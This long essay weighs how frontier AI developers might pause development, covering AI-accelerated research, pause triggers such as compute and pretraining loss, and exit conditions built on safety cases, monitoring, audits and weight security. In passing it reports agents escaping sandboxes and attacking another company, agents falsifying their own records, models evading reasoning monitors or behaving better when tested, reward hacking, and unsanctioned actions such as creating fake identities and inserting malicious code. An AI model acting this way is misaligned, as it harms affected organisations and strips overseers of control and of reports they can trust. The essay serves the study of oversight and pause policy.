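
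nostalgebraist sees no sign that the frontier is moving four times as fast as it did in early 2024, as it should be if AI agents doing research had doubled the pace of a field that reinforcement learning had already doubled. Each company's pace has roughly doubled once, so Anthropic may have made the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 jump, because the agents of the time were too weak.

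Several facts fit this explanation. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. An earlier version of Davidson's post named reinforcement learning as one way progress could have become easier without extra research effort. OpenAI also has capable coding agents, yet on scaling01's trend lines its scores were rising only a little over half as fast as Anthropic's. If agents had caused the doubling at Anthropic, OpenAI should have gotten a similar boost.

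On the other hand, METR's team saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic had also released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its models' scores began to climb faster, so reinforcement learning can explain the acceleration only if the benefit came when the company greatly expanded this kind of training. The two causes can also overlap, since agents that write code and run experiments may have helped Anthropic expand it. Reinforcement learning probably explains a good part of the jump in late 2025, and AI labor probably explains more of the progress since then, but there is too little public evidence to tell precisely how much each contributed.

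The next year should help tell a late gain from reinforcement learning from a strengthening feedback loop. The late gain would leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line of progress, whereas a feedback loop would keep bending the line upward, and other developers with good agents should show the same bend. A bend would be harder to see, however, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on its benchmarks.

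### Who directs the research?

Both explanations describe faster research by people who use AI. Good's argument is about machines that improve themselves, and nobody has yet shown a loop that runs without human direction. According to Anthropic's June post, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but has large gaps in choosing which goals to pursue. METR found in the fall that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Accordingly, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

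Work that still needs people limits how fast AI can improve AI. If people do 10% of the work and AI finishes the other 90% instantly, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already seen it happen, as human code review became a bottleneck when Claude wrote more code. For an intelligence explosion to happen, the human share of the work would have to keep shrinking toward zero, as Tadepalli's capability condition requires.

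A skeptic can argue that the remaining share is the hard part, because choosing problems and recognizing dead ends takes judgment that models may never learn from current training methods. Favaro and Clark reply that most AI progress is incremental. Developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only every few years. Favaro and Clark also think models' judgment is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%.

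But those were moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the results, with information about how each session turned out. The test shows improvement from one model to the next, but it falls well short of showing that Claude could direct a research program.

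Anthropic expects AI to do most of the development work while people continue to set directions and judge results. It also considers full recursive self-improvement possible. In that case, the slight misalignment of today's models could compound as each model built its successor, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control. Alternatively, the models could be aligned and capable enough to solve problems that people have not, or wise enough to stop. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part of the future.

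Competition makes it harder for companies to keep people involved in AI research. By Amdahl's law, a company that cuts the human share of research from 10% to 5% doubles its maximum speed. Much of the remaining human work is reviewing code, judging results and deciding what to build, which is also where people would be most likely to notice a misaligned model. A company with a rival close behind would have to give up speed to keep people doing this work.

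## At what measurable point would development pause?

A company that is cutting human oversight to stay ahead of a rival is unlikely to choose a good moment to stop, so it would have to set the pause point before anybody knows which company the limit will hurt most. The 2023 letter never gave a number for "more powerful than GPT-4". Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic are arguing in public about which number to use.

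A good trigger has to pass five tests. It should track danger, which means going off for models that could do serious harm and staying quiet for the rest. It should give warning, so that developers stop before they build a dangerous model, or at least before they put it to work. It should mean the same thing at every company. A company should not be able to stay under the limit with tricks that leave its models just as capable. And outsiders should be able to check the reading. None of the main candidates does well on all five:

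| Candidate | Tracks danger | Gives warning | Comparable | Hard to game | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one run | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Pretraining loss | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| General capability score | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Good for known dangers | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Speed-up of research | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
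| AI's share of research | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Incidents | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |

### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and impose safety obligations on companies that train such models. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. None of these laws requires a pause, but a pause could use the same kind of threshold.

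Compute is easy to estimate. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at about 40% of their top speed, perform 10^26 operations in about a month. A developer therefore knows before a training run starts whether it will cross the threshold, and an outsider who knows how many chips are at a site can make a fair guess.

A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker each year because developers keep finding better algorithms and data, which let them train a more capable model with the same compute. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. A limit of 10^26 operations would then allow models that would take nearly 10^27 today.

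The American thresholds, set at 10^26 training operations, may already exclude some of the most capable models in the world. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and many far less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

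According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a developer with no limit on its internal pace might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, but much of it now goes into experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that governments were writing laws around ever-larger pretraining runs just as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when somebody uses it.

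Anthropic has been asking since June for the compute threshold to be lowered to 10^25. If efficiency triples every year, the same problem would return in about two years. The lower threshold would also catch weaker models from less efficient developers, which is acceptable if those developers only have to file paperwork but much less so if they have to halt. Compute is therefore a poor way to decide when companies should stop, though it is a reasonable way to decide which ones a regulator should watch.

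### Pretraining loss and Pachocki's proposal

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use pretraining loss, a measure of the model itself, to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it has not seen, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a 37% chance would have a loss of about 0.99, and at 47% its loss would be 0.76. Perplexity is the same measure with the logarithm undone, so it is 2.7 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

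Pachocki thinks this number gets close to the source of a model's intelligence. In his view, developers' many techniques mostly harness an ability that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on an enormous amount of data. OpenAI has tracked its loss privately since at least 2019, and from GPT-3.5 onward it has used internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief. These are the main points on the curve:

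| Point on OpenAI's curve | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| Models begin solving open mathematical problems | About 0.76 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | About 0.68 to 0.70 |

The last row is a forecast, not a proposed limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki admits that he does not know what the new capabilities will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well as models improve, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. So he proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.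 He wants an industry standard that specifies the first limit, but does not say what that limit should be.

There is little time to choose a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate, this would have taken about 17 and 28 months. A limit set before the range that worries Pachocki would have to be in force by about February 2027.

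Loss gives good warning because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and, unlike most benchmarks, it does not eventually reach a maximum score. It may also show a general improvement before anyone has thought of a test for the resulting ability. Cotra has called it a natural measure for setting limits.

It is less clear how closely loss tracks danger. A model with a lower loss is a better predictor, but nobody can tell from the loss what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Loss also barely reflects the arrival of reasoning models, one of the biggest changes of the past few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ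 little in loss, although they were released almost three years apart, before and after that change.

In 2026 the loss began falling about seven times as fast, but scores on general capability indices did not speed up to match. METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which could explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis, from a research note that METR checked less thoroughly than its usual reports.

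Part of the mismatch may be measurement error. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, even OpenAI's own models are not all measured on the same scale.

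### Kaplan's reply

On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and loss an excellent research tool, but explained why he thinks loss would make a bad limit.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures are not comparable. Anthropic's first Claude, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, which, taken at face value, would make it a far better model than anything OpenAI has built since. But each company measures loss on its own code, which may be more or less repetitive than its rival's. Anthropic also splits text into many more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out, and that lowers its loss per token. If one company's model splits a program into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, its total loss is 760. A rival's model that predicts the program equally well but splits it into 2,000 tokens has the same total loss,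 but a loss per token of only 0.38.

Developers could remove that distortion by dividing the total by the number of characters, but their models would still be predicting different code, and neither developer is likely to share its private code with the other. Kaplan would therefore compare only slopes, according to the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). But slopes are distorted in the same way, because doubling the number of tokens halves them too. Percentages are safer, and OpenAI's loss has fallen by 26% since GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's by 28% since the first Claude, which suggests that the two have made similar progress. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine to begin with numbers comparable only within one company. That would work for publishing data, but a common limit would need a separate number for each company, and each would have to trust that its rivals had not chosen a generous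 one.

Kaplan's next objection is that pretraining loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. He compares it with the finished models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
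| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A cap at 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Anthropic's recent models show a smaller reversal of the same kind. An internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4).

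Companies could also game the pretraining loss. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model's weights toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift from the format the model was trained on. Any of these could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. But to look weak on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie than a manipulated loss.

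That contrast is convincing for products but less so for internal models, which the company doesn't need to sell and which may be the first to do dangerous research.

Kaplan's last and most serious objection is that if developers capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper base models, and might quietly move ordinary text prediction into that later stage. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes, as quoted in The Rupture Brief. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a flaw in one of them can teach the model to chase points. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

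Anthropic also released scores from an automated alignment audit of four models that went through the later training stages together. Lower scores mean less misbehavior, and the models with stronger pretraining did better:

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

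This evidence is thin, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better for that reason. Because the comparison varies the strength of the base model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning, it supports the claim that better pretraining helps alignment more than it supports the claim that extra reinforcement learning harms it.

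OpenAI has the opposite worry, that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. Many safety checks rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning. It also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts these findings and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. He replies that the monitoring models will improve too. That may be true, but a more capable monitor does not help much if models no longer write down the reasoning it needs.

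Neither company has shown which kind of training is riskier at the margin. They could test this by training pairs of models to the same capability score, one with more pretraining and one with more reinforcement learning, and comparing how the two behave. Until somebody does, capping only one stage would be a mistake. Under a cap on pretraining, researchers could also still look for better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and progress could jump once developers lifted the cap.

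But Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", not on loss alone, and Kaplan's own summary of the proposal includes the other measurements. Much of the reply is therefore an argument about how heavily the limits should depend on loss.

### A mix of measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people still are in that research.

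Capability scores reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so they are a better guide to what a model can do. But testers can only measure them once the model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. On Kaplan's chart, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 points and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, but Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and Astra with the settings available to the public. That difference in settings could easily explain the three-point gap.

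The limit would also have to cover unreleased models. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. That gap is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which was less than five points.

A plan that uses several measures needs a rule for combining them, and Kaplan does not offer one. Suppose a plan has four measures, each with an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model and a 10% chance of a false alarm on a safe one. If their errors are independent and any one measure can trigger a pause, the plan catches 99.8% of dangerous models but also halts 34% of safe ones. If a pause requires all four, the plan almost never halts a safe model but misses 59% of dangerous ones. In practice their errors would tend to coincide, which would narrow the gap between the two rules. The choice of rule would still matter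 at least as much as the choice of measures, and companies under competitive pressure would have good reason to prefer the rule that requires all four.

Kaplan also links his measures to a suggestion from Amodei. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait before using it to develop more capable AI, which would leave time to evaluate the new model. The wait would begin when training ended, so nobody would have to agree on which score is dangerous. The parties would have to agree on what counts as a new model, because a company that updated one model every week could otherwise claim that it never finished one.

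### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The safety frameworks described earlier set their thresholds by what a model can do. In a controlled setting, an evaluator gives the model a dangerous task, such as Kimi K3's simulated attack on a corporate network, and compares the result with the threshold. These tests are more closely tied to harm than any other measure available in advance. OpenAI has already slowed its work on Astra because of such a threshold.

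These tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, then suspended it because it failed in ways that none of the existing tests had covered. OpenAI sensibly turned those failures into new tests before it restored limited access, but it had first learned of them through use.

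Models may also hide an ability or act more carefully when they recognize a test, in which case their scores understate the danger. The problem grows as models get better at spotting tests. Loss is less vulnerable to this problem because it comes from the raw probabilities of a model that has not yet been through the later training.

Someone then has to decide what score is too high. Anthropic tests whether a model could substitute for the company's own researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A threshold of 60% would have caught only Model 2, so a rule for released models would not have triggered a pause. It is also far from obvious that a model scoring 60% is dangerous and one scoring 55% is not. Companies usually deal with this by setting the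 threshold below the level they fear, which gives them more time but causes more false alarms.

### How fast the research goes, and who does it

If the main danger is an intelligence explosion, the most direct trigger is the pace of research. Anthropic already has such a threshold, set at two years' worth of progress in one year. But nobody can measure the pace precisely. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that required confidence that the pace had doubled would not have triggered a pause, while a rule that required a company to stop unless it could rule out a doubling easily would have. A written pause point therefore has to specify the burden of proof as well as the number. OpenAI put the burden on itself when it slowed work on Astra over a danger it could not rule out.

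A speed-up also takes time to notice, because researchers need several new models to tell a faster trend from one good result. If the pace of progress has doubled and they need six months to be sure, the company will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

Outsiders can't do the calculation from public information either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

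In September Anthropic proposed three things that a company can measure more directly: the share of its AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power among different kinds of work (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The first is meant to show when AI goes from collaborating with people to leading, by making decisions such as which direction research should take. The second matters because an agent may now hand dozens of tasks to other agents, and people can lose track of them.

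The share of work done by AI depends heavily on what the company counts. Anthropic reported that Claude's share of its merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025 and had passed 80% by May 2026. A threshold of 50% of code would have triggered a pause between those dates, while people were still choosing nearly all the goals. The share of important decisions made by AI would be a better measure, but each company would have to judge which decisions were important and who had made them. For example, a researcher who approves an agent's plan in ten seconds could appear in the records as the person who chose it.

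Measures of oversight can mislead in the same way. Anthropic found that its staff had been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often for a year. This could mean that Claude needs less correction or that people are paying less attention. Only a separate check, such as planting known errors and counting how many reviewers catch, could distinguish between these explanations.

Computing power is the easiest of the three for an outsider to verify, and Anthropic thinks it could become "a critical lever" in pacing. A cap on the total computing power a company uses to improve its models would be much harder to escape than a cap on single training runs, because it would also cover experiments. But someone would have to separate that work from safety research, and much research is both. An experiment on reward hacking, for example, may also produce a more useful coding agent.

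### Incidents

The pauses of 2026 mostly followed incidents. When an agent escapes and attacks another company, there is little doubt that something is wrong, and managers can agree to stop within hours, though they would argue for weeks about a benchmark. But by then the harm has already happened. OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to show that a security alarm is false, a rule meant to catch an incident while it is still small.

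Counting incidents would also punish the wrong companies. A developer that monitors every agent will find more escapes than one that monitors a tenth of them. If each detected escape led to a pause, the careful developer would stop more often, and all developers would have a reason to monitor less closely. A fairer rule would penalize incidents that a company missed or concealed more heavily than those it caught and reported quickly.

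Governments may also react to the wrong incident. In June 2026 the Trump administration halted the deployment of Anthropic's Fable after reports of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. It would let the model return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* (2026) that no such fix was possible, because a model that writes secure code well also understands how attacks work. Whether or not he is right, officials worked out what the incident meant and what would end the halt only after it happened, which a pause point fixed in advance is supposed to avoid.

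### Where OpenAI and Anthropic agree

Pachocki and Kaplan want much the same thing. Both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In a September essay covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Both have published figures their companies once kept secret, and both regard loss as useful but want several measures. Anthropic intends to share more data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage.

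Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about what a limit should mainly apply to. Pachocki favors the base model, since he thinks most surprising abilities begin there. Kaplan would focus on the finished model and what people do with it, because a limit on the base model would push companies toward the kind of training he trusts less. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that they also disagree on the threshold for slowing down.

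The companies could settle the disagreement about measures fairly easily by reporting loss, capability scores and research speed for a year and comparing which gave the earliest reliable warning. But OpenAI's loss may within months enter the range that worries Pachocki, and the two companies have not agreed on a threshold for any measure at which both would stop.

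## What would have to be achieved before development resumed?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a threshold for stopping, they would still have to agree on when to resume. The 2023 letter relied on a six-month time limit, and in October OpenAI resumed training because it was satisfied with its own new safeguards. Rivals would want a firmer condition from each other. But developers must also be able to meet that condition, or the pause becomes a ban, so the pause must allow the research needed to meet it.

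### What would stop and what would go on

OpenAI's August pause covered only some reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company continued smaller-scale training to study model behavior and test its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI had also restricted tests of frontier models that could run code or reach outside tools.

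A pause meant to let alignment and security catch up would have to cover more than that:

| Activity | During the pause | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining more capable models | Stops | Some safety experiments need small pretraining runs |
| Reinforcement learning on frontier models | Stops | The same methods teach models to behave well |
| Internal use of the newest models | Only for approved, monitored work | Safety researchers want the best models too |
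| AI-run research on better AI | Stops | Much of it is also safety research |
| Safety research on existing models | Continues | It may produce more capable models |
| Existing products | Continue | They earn the money for the next models |

One simple rule would allow any training that doesn't produce a model more capable than the best one that existed when the pause began. Researchers could then train small models as often as they liked. They might still find better algorithms that way, which would speed up development once the pause ended.

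Internal use needs firm limits because the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype. But a complete ban would take the strongest research assistants away from the people trying to end the pause. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which considers how the US government could run a single national project, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the project's board set red lines on how much authority AI systems have in research. Companies could do the same, for example by letting a model run safety experiments but not change the code that trains its successor.

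### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs write them for regulators. Hastings-Woodhouse would require one at each checkpoint before the project could move to its next stage. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, so a model would stay paused if nobody were sure it was safe.

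A developer could argue that a frontier model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. METR accepted a version of the first argument when it judged that Anthropic's July models posed little risk from automated research. That argument gets weaker with every generation, and OpenAI already rates its best models as Critical for cyberattacks. Developers will increasingly have to rely on the other two arguments, which depend on monitoring and alignment.

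The evidence for monitoring is stronger. In tests on 2025 models, Anthropic found that a model could not reason about malicious tasks undetected when monitors read both its reasoning and its outputs. Newer models are harder to monitor. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that in some sabotage and sandbox tests, GPT-6.2 models evaded monitors that read only their reasoning more often than earlier models had, but rarely evaded monitors that saw everything they did.

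An exit condition would have to set a limit on how often a monitor may miss an attempt to get past it. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000. To show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 attempts, all of which must fail. But the result only covers attempts like the ones they made, and a more capable model may find others. The testers should therefore include people or models that the developer did not choose, and repeat the tests on each new model.

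Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which models used tools, but by November it monitored all such internal uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This wider coverage does not show how many problems the monitoring detects.

### Could anyone tell that a model would not try?

A monitor catches bad behavior, but to argue that a model would not misbehave in the first place, a developer has to know the model's goals. Asking the model is not enough if its answers might be deceptive.

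Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a secret aim in a model and asking others to find it. When Anthropic tried this in 2025, three of four teams succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. The experiment showed that auditors need deep access. But three out of four is far from reliable, and a planted aim may be easier to find than one that emerged by accident in a much larger model. A strong condition for ending a pause would require auditors to find nearly all planted aims in models close to the frontier, including models trained to hide them.

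Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle settle the matter more directly. In an earlier essay, Amodei described the goal as a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thought researchers were on the right track but worried that AI was advancing faster than they were. Doctors know roughly how often an MRI misses a tumor, but there is no comparable figure for how often interpretability tools miss a dangerous aim in a frontier model. Findings from these tools can therefore support a safety case but are not yet sufficient on their own.

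Developers could also track whether alignment is getting easier or harder. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests monitoring problems such as reward hacking, deception and jailbreaks. Alignment is probably manageable if fixes for these problems keep working as models grow, but probably not if each new generation needs new fixes. This trend is a useful warning sign but a poor basis on its own for resuming development, because it can change with the next model.

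### Security

Researchers at RAND published the standard scale for protecting model weights in 2024. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should keep out:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
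| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

If a pause is meant to keep a rival state from gaining a dangerous model, only security level 4 or 5 is enough. Hastings-Woodhouse notes RAND's finding that developers may be unable to stop theft by a motivated state without government help. When Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, they were not meant to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company. Requiring level 5 before development resumed could therefore keep careful companies paused for years unless their governments gave them intelligence, vetted their staff and helped protect their buildings.

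RAND's scale rates security against people who want to steal a model. In the 2026 incidents, models tried to get out, or at least to reach something outside. A company could keep out every foreign spy and still fail to contain its own AI agents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

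The security condition needs two tests. An outside team with plenty of time and money and a stolen employee login should fail to copy the weights, and capable agents should fail to leave their sandbox unnoticed. The second test involves two defenses, the sandbox and a monitor, which may not be independent. If the sandbox stops 99% of escape attempts and the monitor independently catches 99% of the rest, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds unnoticed. Unnoticed escapes would be much more likely if an agent that beats the sandbox also knows how to beat the monitor. OpenAI's agents worked on falsifying their own records in July, which is a reason to test both defenses against the same agents at the same time.

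### Who could judge success?

Developers know their models best, but they also want to resume development. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic also halted some of its own training that summer.

Government institutes can test models and publish unwelcome results. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5. But the institute could not order either company to stop.

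Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. These evaluators could judge a safety case better than anyone who sees only a public report, but they too lack the power to enforce their view. Hastings-Woodhouse would give that power to a board of technical experts, which Congress would authorize to approve or reject the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not also be measuring it. The proposal is for a government project, but Congress could give a regulator similar powers over companies.

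A board would still need good judgment, and some evidence suggests that experts often disagree at first. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude. At first they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% among the judgments in which they expressed strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

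Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised estimated agreement to 77%. A board deciding whether to end a pause could hold similar discussions, but it would still have to decide the close cases. It should state in advance which test results would count as a failure, so that its decision depends less on members' general impressions.

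### Could AI do the safety research?

How long a pause lasts depends partly on how much AI can speed up the work. The most encouraging result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Teams of five Claude agents worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking.

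Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one GPU, and saw how much closer the model had come to a perfect score on several safety tests. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate monitor rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used test data. Any method that noticeably damaged a model's general abilities failed.

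The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test they did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When they optimized for a single test, the gains did not carry over to others, which suggests that a condition for ending a pause should use several tests and keep some of them secret.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas in total for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

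The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. More tellingly, agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Expert guidance may therefore no longer be what limits progress on faults that can already be measured.

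Models are much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* includes 92 pairs of proposals, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 also reached 69% on 74 pairs that addressed different research questions. A reader on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used little reasoning and no web search. Both the researchers and the model might do better with more time.

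Models do better when they can learn from results than when they have to make a judgment before anyone has tried anything, as they must in TASTE. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The skill Sherburn measured is as useful for making AI more capable as for making it safer, so a pause would have to direct it toward safety.

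frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, draws the line in roughly the same place. AI can take over "number-go-up" tasks, where anyone can check the score, while people still have to decide which numbers matter and whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. Unfortunately, that last question is the one an exit condition has to answer. By Amdahl's law, if half the work needed to end a pause has no reliable score, AI could at most halve the length of the pause.

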